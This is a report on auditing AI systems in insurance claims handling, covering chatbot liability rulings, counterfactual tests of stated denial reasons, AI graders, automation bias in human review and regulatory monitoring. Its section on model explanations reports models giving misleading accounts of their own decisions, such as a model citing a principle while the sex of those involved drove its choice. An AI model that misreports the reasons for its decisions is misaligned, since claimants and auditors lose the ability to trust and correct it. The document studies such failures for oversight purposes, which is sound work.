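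The court thought the company should have made the answers about qualifications safe before launch, because patients were obviously going to ask about them. This is the most useful point for an auditor, since "Am I covered?" is at least as predictable a question for an insurer. The court left open whether a company is liable for answers that a user provokes with leading questions, so an audit should report those answers separately. The company may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

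In another German case, a court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defense that users could check for themselves. A disclaimer didn't protect Google either, according to ASIS International, and the company said it would appeal.

These rulings don't bind American courts, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports no known similar US decision as of June. A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

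American insurers could limit what they owe when a chatbot wrongly promises coverage, because US courts have traditionally been reluctant to let a misstatement create coverage that the policy excludes. If a chatbot wrongly tells a homeowner they aren't covered, the policy still applies, but that helps only if the homeowner finds out in time.

### Testing whether the stated reason is real

To find out whether a stated reason caused the decision, the auditor removes or reverses the cited fact and runs the claim again. Suppose the letter cites a slow leak, but the auditor suspects that the fraud score caused the denial. The auditor makes four versions of the file, runs each 20 times and counts the denials. The last three columns show three possible results.

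| Version of the file | Leak drives denials | Fraud score drives denials | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak, high score (original) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sudden break, high score | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Slow leak, low score | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Sudden break, low score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor has to change the cited fact alone, the suspected hidden factor alone, and both together. Changing only the cited fact barely reduces denials in either of the last two columns, although the letter's reason is false in one and incomplete in the other, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases from that test alone.

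As in the paired tests, one run of each version proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same objection to existing tests of models' explanations. It also notes that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision, so the auditor should leave the insurer's instructions about explanations in place.

This kind of test is affordable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that edits prompts to find out why a model behaved as it did. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed two misleading labels in the code. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. Claim files are longer than most of those prompts and would cost more to test, but an auditor could probably still test hundreds of denials. The researchers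 relied on the measured changes rather than the written explanations, many of which they expected to be partly wrong.

The auditor may be able to settle the question sooner by checking the software's records. If the software applied fixed rules, the auditor can work out from them exactly which facts caused the denial.

### How well models explain their own decisions

Models' explanations are informative but not reliable enough to accept without testing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models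 were wrong about the second answer.

GPT-5.2 gave one of those explanations when it had to choose whether a car should hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor reading only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered, so explanations can't replace the paired tests for discrimination.

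In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match clients with financial advisors and name the three facts that mattered most. They then changed each fact to see whether the choice changed, and separately kept each fact while hiding the others. On either test, in about 58% of cases a fact the model hadn't named mattered more than one it had named. Chance explains some of this, because the researchers tried each change only three times and picked the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed facts. The first fact a model named was usually important, so an auditor with a small budget should be more suspicious of the second and third reasons in a letter.

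A reason can also be true but useless to the claimant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home, which disqualifies it separately. A model explained only the first reason, so if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be rejected again. A homeowner would face the same problem if a letter asked for a missing invoice but not for the missing photographs.

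When a denial had several reasons, the strongest of 20 models gave explanations that could lead to a different outcome in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for small models. These figures are generous, because an explanation passed if any change to the facts it cited would have changed the outcome, even a change it didn't suggest. Asking for every reason improved the scores of all 14 openly available models that had scored below 90%. One strong model's score fell from 97% to 58% when it was given the request and the decision but not the rules. An insurer should therefore give the model that writes its letters the policy and the full list of reasons, and an auditor should check that the insurer does so.

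### Using AI graders

A language model can read far more letters and conversations than an expert, and it can be about as reliable on narrow questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three AI graders scored 341 specific points in answers to legal questions. The AI graders agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict (kappa of 0.708 to 0.726) slightly more than the individual attorneys did (0.644). The AI grader the researchers chose wrongly passed 5.6% of the points and wrongly failed 7.0%.

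Agreement is worse on broad questions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked AI graders whether selected passages adequately explained human rights rulings. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best (kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and that estimate is uncertain because it comes from just 30 documents. An auditor should therefore use an AI grader to check whether the policy contains a quoted exclusion, and have people judge whether the whole letter is adequate.

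The wording of the question matters just as much. When Arunkumar V asked three AI graders whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly and could hardly tell the useful ones from the useless. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time. The weakest did so only 67% of the time, so the auditor also has to test the specific grader being used.

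An audit that uses two AI graders still needs experts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI graders agree with each other more than with people, which suggests they share some mistakes. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, shows how to check for this. Two graders scored 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labeled those 252, plus 252 on which the graders agreed, without seeing either grader's verdict. The results imply that both graders were wrong on about 6% of the answers they agreed on, and that these accounted for more than half of the better grader's mistakes. An auditor who checked only the disagreements would have missed these shared mistakes.

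Switching graders in that study also raised scores by 4 to 15 percentage points, although the main comparisons between models held. A shift of that size is tolerable when ranking two chatbots, but it could change which side of the 7% benchmark an insurer falls on.

Even a good grader overestimates how common rare faults are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 letters misstate the policy, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound letters. It flags 18 bad letters and 49 sound ones, so the apparent error rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. As with any computer check, experts can correct for this by reading all 67 flagged letters and a random sample of the other 933.

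The right sample size depends on how well the AI grader predicts the experts' verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats this as two-stage sampling, in which every sampled item gets a cheap AI grade and a subset also gets an expert grade, and it provides a way to calculate the size of both groups. It criticizes the common practice of checking a grader on whichever examples are convenient. The grader's agreement with experts varies with the type of item, so a grader checked only on homeowners letters needs a new check before it grades health denials.

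## Testing whether human review changes decisions

Insurers often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision, and several states require this for health denials. But such a rule doesn't ensure that the person examines the claim, and sign-off without that examination is nominal human review. Cigna doctors, for example, reportedly approved PxDx denials in batches without opening the files. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. An auditor therefore has to test whether reviewers would change a wrong recommendation.

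### What real review requires

A reviewer needs access to the file, competence, time, and the authority to disagree without penalty. If any of these is missing, the review may be a formality.

Adjusters need access to the original documents, because an adjuster who sees only the software's summary of a plumber's invoice can't tell that the summary left out the second page.

Competence helps people resist bad advice, but experts sometimes follow it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

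Reviewers can end up with less time per decision even if no one decides to cut it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If ten people each spend 40 hours a week on review, the time available per decision falls from 24 minutes to less than five.

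Reviewers can have formal authority to override software but little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Extra work can discourage reviewers from overriding an AI, though less obviously than the discipline that naviHealth staff allegedly risked for missing their target. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more effort. An insurer that lets adjusters accept a denial with one click but makes them write a memo to reverse it should expect fewer reversals.

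### Five tests of past reviews

The auditor should start with logs from before the insurer learned of the audit, because people may take more care when they know someone is watching. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight Colorado unemployment benefits adjudicators write follow-up questions for old claims. When quality reviewers compared the questions written without AI during the trial with those originally sent, they preferred the trial questions 56% of the time and the originals 26% of the time. The adjudicators in the trial may have taken more care because they were being observed, but they may also have had less time pressure or been more skilled than those who wrote the originals.

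The first test compares the time spent on each file with the length of the record. Wisedocs (2026), a company that sells claims software, estimates that a person needs up to three or four hours to review a 1,000-page claim file, but 15 to 20 minutes with AI summaries. Reading the whole file would take a pace of about five pages a minute in the longer time and at least 50 in the shorter one, so a reviewer with AI summaries is mostly reviewing the summary. That may be acceptable if the summary is accurate, which the auditor has to test separately. The auditor can get a more reliable baseline by timing the reviewers who re-decide the same files blind.

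Next, the auditor checks which documents the reviewer opened before signing off. For a pipe claim, these would include the invoice, the photographs and the policy. If a log shows that the reviewer never opened a separate document, they didn't read it, but opening a document doesn't prove that they read it. If the insurer combines the whole file into one PDF, the log may not even show which pages appeared on screen.

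The third test is how often each reviewer disagrees with the AI, and in which direction. Suppose the AI recommends 800 approvals and 200 denials, and a reviewer changes 40 approvals to denials but never reverses a denial. The reviewer has offered no protection against wrongful denial, even though the overall disagreement rate of 4% looks like independent judgment. Reviewers can be compared fairly only if they receive similar claims.

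The auditor then requests staff targets, scorecards and bonus rules. A target can reward speed, agreement with the AI, or a low rate of payment. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, according to the EDPS. If an insurer introduced a target partway through the period, the auditor can compare disagreement rates before and after.

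Interviews come last so that the auditor can ask about particular files. Reviewers should speak without their managers present. The auditor can ask them which document settled the claim, when they last reversed a denial, and what happened afterward. Staff may also know about faults that don't appear in the logs. TechSpot reported that one adjuster told WIRED his company's AI often misclassified claims and wrote faulty summaries, which created more work for adjusters.

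### Why a low disagreement rate is ambiguous

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That could mean the system was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it. A high agreement rate is just as ambiguous in claims handling. In this example, two insurers each review 1,000 AI recommendations, and the only mistakes are wrongful denials.

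| | Accurate model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials recommended | 30 | 100 |
| Caught by reviewers | 30 (100%) | 30 (30%) |
| Disagreement rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrongful denials that remain | 0 | 70 (7%) |

The disagreement rates are identical, but the second insurer still wrongly denies 70 claims. Its reviewers only reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%.

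The 30% catch rate is realistic for some kinds of review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

Reviewers can also turn correct recommendations into wrong decisions. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *h* is the share of its correct recommendations that they spoil, then:

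Remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

With *e* at 10% and *c* at 30%, the remaining error rate is 7% if reviewers leave every correct recommendation unchanged. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations, the error rate rises to 8.8%. If they wrongly change more than about 3.3%, human review adds more errors than it removes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. An examiner needs to check enough files before drawing that conclusion. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, ten randomly chosen files have a 35% chance of containing no errors, while 50 files have a 0.5% chance.

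### Planting known errors

Blind re-decision can distinguish the two insurers because it shows how often the model was wrong and how many of those mistakes reviewers left uncorrected. But a sample of 109 files from a model with a 10% error rate would contain only about 11 wrong recommendations, too few for a good estimate of the share that reviewers catch. The auditor can get more errors to measure by planting known ones in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray screening and tells screeners immediately whether they caught each one.

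The auditor takes closed claim files for which blind reviewers have already agreed on the correct outcome, copies them, changes the names and claim numbers, and attaches a wrong AI recommendation to each. The evidence stays intact, so a careful reviewer can find the mistake. In the pipe claim, the wrong recommendation might be to deny the claim as a slow leak, even though the second page of the invoice describes a sudden break.

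The test must not harm a claimant, so the auditor should never put a false recommendation on a live claim. Other safeguards are also necessary:

- The system blocks letters, payments and fraud referrals from the copied files.
- Someone outside the claims team keeps a list of the copies and removes them afterward.
- The insurer provides extra staff time so that the copies don't delay real claims, especially urgent ones.
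- If a reviewer tries to call the claimant or a doctor, the call goes to the test team, which records it as further investigation.

Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when or in which files. The copies should be rare, perhaps 1% or 2% of the queue, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports image-labeling experiments in which workers missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one study, they missed over half when 10% of the images were targets. If an auditor planted an error in every fifth file, reviewers would probably become more alert than on an ordinary day.

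The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Claims reviewers might also object to correct recommendations, and one who objected to every denial could appear very good at catching wrongful ones. The auditor therefore has to add copies with correct recommendations and count false alarms.

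The test should include decisions that are too harsh and decisions that are too generous, because reviewers may not treat the two kinds of error equally. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a student's work with a wrong score of 5 out of 10, labeled as either a colleague's or an AI's. The correct score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the score was too low, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labeled as an AI's (about 14% in the raw averages). When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. If adjusters behave similarly, they will be less likely to correct an AI's unfair denials than a colleague's.

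Suppose reviewers correct 30 of 100 planted denials. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 21% to 40%. If the model's 10% error rate is accurate, about 6% to 8% of claims remain wrongly denied after review. The estimate is much less precise for a single reviewer. Someone who catches three of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the insurer shouldn't discipline anyone on that evidence.

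### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. The experiment closest to claims work is a randomized trial by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLMs in social services*. They asked 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

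On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers given no suggestion were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. The drop was largest, from 75% to about 30%, on questions that people could usually answer without help, though there were only four of these. A wrong recommendation could therefore lead an adjuster to decide an easy claim incorrectly.

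Caseworkers said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, regardless of the chatbot's quality, and their opinion of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). Examiners therefore have good reason not to rely on reviewers who say in interviews that they would notice a bad model. The median time per question was nearly the same with and without suggestions (37 and 38 seconds), so a normal review time doesn't prove independent judgment.

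Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given recommendations without planted errors. The difference was probably larger in the three affected cases, because the average also includes the three cases without planted errors.

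*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect. Pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7% isn't the share of AI errors the experts missed. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in 29 assessments, so they changed their minds for the worse more often than for the better. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

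### When review helps

Review can work well when people form their own view and then check the AI's evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 correct answers.

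The sources also made some wrong answers more persuasive. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. In claims handling, a wrong denial that quotes a real exclusion may be harder to catch than one that cites nothing, so the planted errors should include both kinds.

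All of those physicians decided first, so the experiment can't establish that the order caused the improvement. A randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the combined approach in that trial didn't clearly outperform AI alone, and that in an earlier trial, physicians who made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 also took longer.

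Deciding first still helps an audit because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation. The auditor can then count how often adjusters changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's recommendation, which can't be counted from an ordinary log. Since deciding first requires a full reading of each file, an insurer might reserve it for urgent care, large losses and a random share of other denials. For the remaining claims, the insurer can show reviewers the original evidence beside the recommendation and make disagreeing as easy as agreeing.

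### Quick sign-off on simple claims

Quick handling doesn't prove that a decision was right, but insurers can reasonably argue that some claims need only a few seconds. A clerk can confirm almost at once that a bill is an exact duplicate, and a long review of every small claim would delay payment to everyone. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues found that AI saved four seconds on average, a difference that could easily be chance. There was a hint that it sped up claims that already took two to five minutes, and adjudicators said it helped them confirm that easy cases needed little work.

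To test an insurer's argument that reviewers denied claims quickly because the claims were simple, the auditor and the insurer first define a simple claim by facts known before the AI makes a recommendation, such as the amount, the type of loss and the number of documents. Defining it by how quickly someone signed off would count a neglected complex claim as simple. The auditor then has blind reviewers re-decide a random sample of 299 quick denials. If they agree with every denial, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If they would reverse 15, or about 5%, the claims were not as simple as the insurer thought.

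Quick approvals need less scrutiny if the amount is right. A quick denial could pass the accuracy test and still break a law that requires a clinician to exercise independent judgment, so the auditor should report accuracy and legal compliance separately.

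## Correcting failures and monitoring between examinations

After a failed test, the examiner writes a criticism and the insurer has to respond. The easiest response is to pay the homeowner in that file and remind staff to read policies carefully. A reminder, like State Farm General's staff meetings, may help people who forgot to send a letter, but a program will repeat its mistake on every similar claim until someone changes it.

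Reminding adjusters to check the software more closely helps only a little. In the earlier example of a model that was wrong on 10% of claims, if reviewers caught 50% of the errors instead of 30%, 5% of claims would still be wrong, and the extra attention would probably fade.

### From one denial to a tested repair

Suppose the examiner's sample includes a claim from a homeowner whose supply line broke suddenly. The insurer denied the claim under her policy's exclusion for water damage from leakage "over a period of weeks or months". The insurer agrees with the examiner's criticism of the denial and looks for the cause. It finds in its logs that the program that divides policies into short passages had cut the exclusion after the word "leakage", so the recommender treated every leak as excluded.

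The insurer should confirm the cause by experiment. Engineers should restore the missing words, change nothing else and run the claim 20 times. If the missing words caused the denial, the recommendation should switch to payment. Another reminder to the model to read exclusions carefully couldn't restore words it never received.

The retest needs files the engineers haven't seen, because they could otherwise keep adjusting the program until the known failures passed. It should also include claims for real slow leaks, which the policy excludes. A fix that disabled the exclusion would pay every wrongly denied claim, but it would also pay these. If blind reviewers agree with the repaired program on all 299 randomly chosen water claims, the examiner can rule out an error rate of 1% or more on water claims with 95% confidence.

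Most states typically confirm a repair during the next examination, which may be years away, according to a July letter from ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, in NAIC's collection of industry comments, *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026). ACLI lists several kinds of evidence that a repair worked. Sampling results and records of the system change are the strongest because they bear directly on the fault. Training records show only that training took place, and a low rate of repeat complaints is weak evidence when few claimants can detect the error.

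### Building the look-back list

The repair protects only future claimants, so the insurer also needs a look-back review, in which it re-decides every past claim the fault may have affected and pays what it owes. It identifies those claims from the conditions that trigger the fault.

| Filter | Claims left |
|---|---|
| Homeowners claims decided from March 1, when the cut text went live, to June 10, when the insurer restored it | 28,000 |
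| The loss involved water | 7,000 |
| The policy contained the cut exclusion | 3,000 |
| The insurer denied the claim or the homeowner withdrew it | 680 |

The list covers claims from the date the fault began, even if nobody noticed it until May. It includes claims regardless of the reason given in each letter, since a letter may cite something else. If the program could apply the exclusion to part of a loss, the insurer would have to add partly paid claims. The insurer should also check every other program that used the cut text and review the logs of any chatbot that may have persuaded people not to file.

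To test the filters, the auditor reads a random sample of the 4,000 water claims on other policies. If the auditor reads 299 claims and finds no sign of the fault, it probably affected fewer than 40 of the 4,000.

Qualified reviewers then decide the 680 claims again without seeing the original outcome. Suppose they find that the insurer should have paid 410 claims, was right not to pay 230, and lacks enough evidence to decide 40. At an average of $8,000 per claim, the insurer owes $3.28 million plus any interest, and it must ask the homeowners in the 40 undecided claims for the missing evidence. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every file, the review takes 1,360 hours and costs $136,000 at $100 an hour.

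The insurer should send the money without waiting for people to ask. If it only invited them to reapply, and they did so at the rate that Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials (about 11.5%), it would repay about 47 of the 410.

ACLI asks regulators not to require company-wide repairs when a problem is limited to one state, product, system or period. That is reasonable if the logs show that the problem is limited, but software faults usually affect more than one state. If the 680 claims were spread evenly over 20 states, the examiner who found the fault could reopen only 34 of them. In a discussion document in NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization (D) Working Group* (2026), regulators asked how to encourage insurers to fix a problem in other states once one state has found it. ACLI mainly replied that regulators should be more open with insurers, which would do little for the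 other 646 homeowners. A multistate settlement like Allstate's over Colossus is a stronger tool.

ACLI has a better argument on self-reporting. It says that states are inconsistent in how they treat companies that report their own mistakes, which discourages disclosure, and it wants prompt repair and repayment to count in an insurer's favor. Regulators could reasonably reduce a fine on those grounds, provided the insurer has completed the look-back review.

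### When a vendor built the software

The insurer is responsible for the repair and the repayment even if a vendor wrote the program, though it may recover the cost under its contract with the vendor. ACLI says that outside administrators often hold the records examiners want and that insurers have limited power to negotiate with vendors. Those are good reasons to allow more time for documents, but they don't justify leaving a faulty program running, because the insurer can send the affected claims to its staff in the meantime. The regulator should also find out which other insurers use the same version.

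The NAIC's draft vendor framework originally covered claims. Under the December 2025 version in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), vendors would have to register before insurers could use their models in work that directly affects consumers, including claims and reviews of medical necessity. States could disapprove individual models, and insurers would remain fully responsible for complying with the law.

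Twenty-three interested parties sent comments. Insurers' groups questioned whether states have authority over vendors, and warned that registration would raise costs, expose trade secrets and drive away vendors for whom insurance is a sideline. Verisk, which sells data and models to insurers, wanted to leave claims out, partly to protect fraud investigations. A consumer advocate for auto owners replied that when people complain, regulators say they have no mandate to investigate how insurers arrived at claim payments.

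The industry largely got the scope it wanted. By March, regulators had agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that month. Their July draft covered only those two functions, and only in property and casualty insurance, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for August. The NAIC scheduled another session for November 16. Under the July scope, companies that supply car valuations and length-of-stay predictions for claims would not have to register for that work, so regulators would still have to reach them through insurers.

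That route can work when a regulator is willing to use it. NAIC (2025) minutes describe a vendor that hadn't supplied information regulators needed. Regulators drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using the vendor, and the information arrived soon afterward.

### What the annual statement can detect

Between examinations, regulators rely heavily on the Market Conduct Annual Statement (MCAS), in which insurers report counts of claims, complaints and lawsuits for each state and line of insurance. The states own the data and keep each company's figures confidential. Analysts compare companies and look more closely at the unusual ones, which can lead to an examination.

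NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Ratios 2026* (2025) gives the formulas. For homeowners and private auto insurance, the first ratio is:

Share closed without payment = claims closed without payment ÷ (claims closed with payment + claims closed without payment)

For health insurance, excluding pharmacy claims, it is:

Share denied = (in-network denials + out-of-network denials) ÷ claims received

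The homeowners ratio can include claims closed without payment because the loss was smaller than the deductible, so it isn't a denial rate. The NAIC breaks down unpaid pet insurance claims by reason, including small losses and missing documents, but doesn't do this for its homeowners ratios.

| AI fault | Homeowners: share closed without payment | Health: share denied |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | Rises | Rises |
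| Wrongful approvals | Falls | Falls |
| Underpayment | No change | No change |
| False statement that stops someone from filing | No change | No change |
| Wrongful refusal of prior authorization | Not applicable | Usually no change, since there may never be a bill |

Health insurers report how many prior authorization requests they approve and deny, so a state can calculate that rate itself. None of the NAIC's 19 standard health ratios covers it, but one of the ratios for short-term health plans does.

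Ratios that measure speed can make a bad program look good. One health insurance ratio is the share of in-network denials that the insurer made within 30 days, and a program that wrongly denied claims in one second would improve it. For homeowners insurance, the NAIC measures the share of paid claims that took more than 60 days, which excludes wrongly denied claims.

Even a fault that moves a ratio may be too small to see. If the insurer with the cut exclusion closes 100,000 homeowners claims in the year, the figures look like this:

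| Claims | Number closed | Closed without payment, if decided correctly | Closed without payment, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water claims under the cut exclusion | 3,000 | 270 (9.0%) | 680 (22.7%) |
| All other claims | 97,000 | 29,730 (30.6%) | 29,730 (30.6%) |
| Whole company | 100,000 | 30,000 (30.0%) | 30,410 (30.4%) |

The rate more than doubles for the affected claims, but the insurer's overall ratio rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A hailstorm could easily cause a change that large. If the insurer also began paying 500 small claims that it used to refuse, the ratio would fall to 29.9%, and the insurer would appear to be treating customers better.

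The data also arrive late. Insurers file homeowners figures by April 30 of the following year and health figures by May 31. A fault in handling homeowners claims that began on March 1, 2026 might not appear in a filing until 14 months later.

### Weekly alerts and other signals

An insurer can detect the same fault within days if it tracks each stratum separately. If *n* is the number of claims closed in a week and *p* is the usual share closed without payment, a simple rule sends an alert when the number closed without payment exceeds:

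*np* + 3√[*np*(1 − *p*)]

The insurer closes about 206 of these water claims a week, normally about 19 of them without payment. The formula gives a threshold of 30.9, so 31 unpaid claims in a week set off the alert. With the fault, the insurer would expect about 47 unpaid claims a week, so the alert would almost certainly come in the first week. By chance alone, a stratum of this size would reach 31 in about 0.3% of weeks. An insurer tracking 100 such strata would get about 17 false alerts a year, few enough to investigate.

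Claims in very small strata need to be combined over several weeks. ACLI makes a similar point about annual ratios, noting that a 50% exception rate based on two claims represents one transaction.

Complaints can reveal faults that ratios don't show, especially if the insurer records which program and version handled each claim. ACLI objects that states often don't tell insurers which complaints the state has confirmed, or why. Regulators should share that information because it would help insurers find the causes of faults sooner.

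Consumers' use of AI is making complaint counts harder to interpret. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association surveyed its members, and 86% of respondents had noticed more consumer messages written with AI, according to NAMIC (2026), another insurers' trade group. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, since only 5% kept formal figures. If complaining becomes easier, complaints may rise at an insurer whose decisions haven't changed, so regulators should compare insurers over the same period. Respondents reported such messages most often in a few areas, including disputes over total-loss valuations, according to NAIC's *Market Regulation and Consumer Affairs (D) Committee* (2026). AI may therefore help some people notice underpayments that they would once have accepted.

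The time from complete evidence to denial and the rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI are also worth tracking in each stratum. If the time suddenly drops, claims may have stopped reaching a person. If the disagreement rate falls from 5% to 1% after an upgrade, re-deciding a few dozen files blind each month and combining the results over time will help show whether the model improved.

### Testing each change before release

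The insurer could have caught the cut exclusion before March 1 by running a fixed test set of closed claims for which reviewers had already agreed on the right outcomes. It should run the set before introducing any new model, prompt or policy form, and after any change to how software divides or searches documents. Vendors may update a model without notice, so the insurer should also run the set on a regular schedule.

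The insurer needs to write down the results that stop a release before it sees any scores. Reasonable limits would stop a new version that:

- wrongly denies any urgent or very large claim that the old version decided correctly
- makes at least five more errors than the old version in any stratum
- repeats a fault that the insurer has already repaired
- omits a required notice from a letter

An overall score isn't enough because it can hide new errors concentrated in one type of claim. Suppose the old version is right on 460 of 500 test claims and the new one on 468. The new version fixed 20 errors and introduced 12, and 11 of those 12 are water claims under one policy form, where it fixed nothing. The limit on errors by stratum would block the release despite the higher total.

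New policy wording takes extra work to test because no closed claims exist under it yet. Reviewers can reuse the facts of old claims, but they have to decide what the insurer would pay under the new wording. The insurer should also add a few claims affected by each repaired fault to the test set and withhold the answers from the people who build the software.

A fixed test set can't detect drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when claims change but the model stays the same. For example, plumbers might adopt a new invoice layout while the test set still contains the old one. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that a speaker at an NAIC discussion called drift "a major concern". Detecting drift requires recent claims, which the weekly alerts and monthly blind reviews provide.

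Stopping a program also leaves claims waiting. At the same discussion, the consumer advocate Eric Ellsworth called for a clear process for returning work to a person when a model can't handle it. An insurer that has cut its claims staff may have nobody to take that work, so it should rehearse a shutdown.

### The argument over modernizing market conduct regulation

The NAIC is reviewing the whole system of market conduct regulation, including its data, the examiners' handbook, cooperation between states and oversight of vendors. According to the committee's August minutes, regulators spent 2026 gathering views and aimed to release draft recommendations before their November meeting. They plan to design the changes in 2027 and introduce them from late 2027 through 2028. Individual states can move sooner. Rabb (2026) reported in *Florida Regulators Mulling New Rules on Market Conduct Exams,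 Reporting* that Florida is considering a new rule on what triggers an examination.

Insurers complain most about duplication and cost. ACLI says that several states ask the same questions at different times, that examiners interpret the handbook inconsistently, and that outside consultants charge more while they learn the business. It wants insurers to be able to give all states a single answer where possible. AHIP, which represents health insurers, wants regulators to analyze the whole market first and then focus on companies that differ from their peers.

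States have a strong reason to share the work of examining AI, because one version of a program may decide claims in many states. A lead state could examine the program's logs and test results on behalf of the others. Each state would still need its own sample of claims, because laws and policy forms differ. AHIP's approach saves effort, but it depends on data that can reveal a bad program, which the current ratios often can't do.

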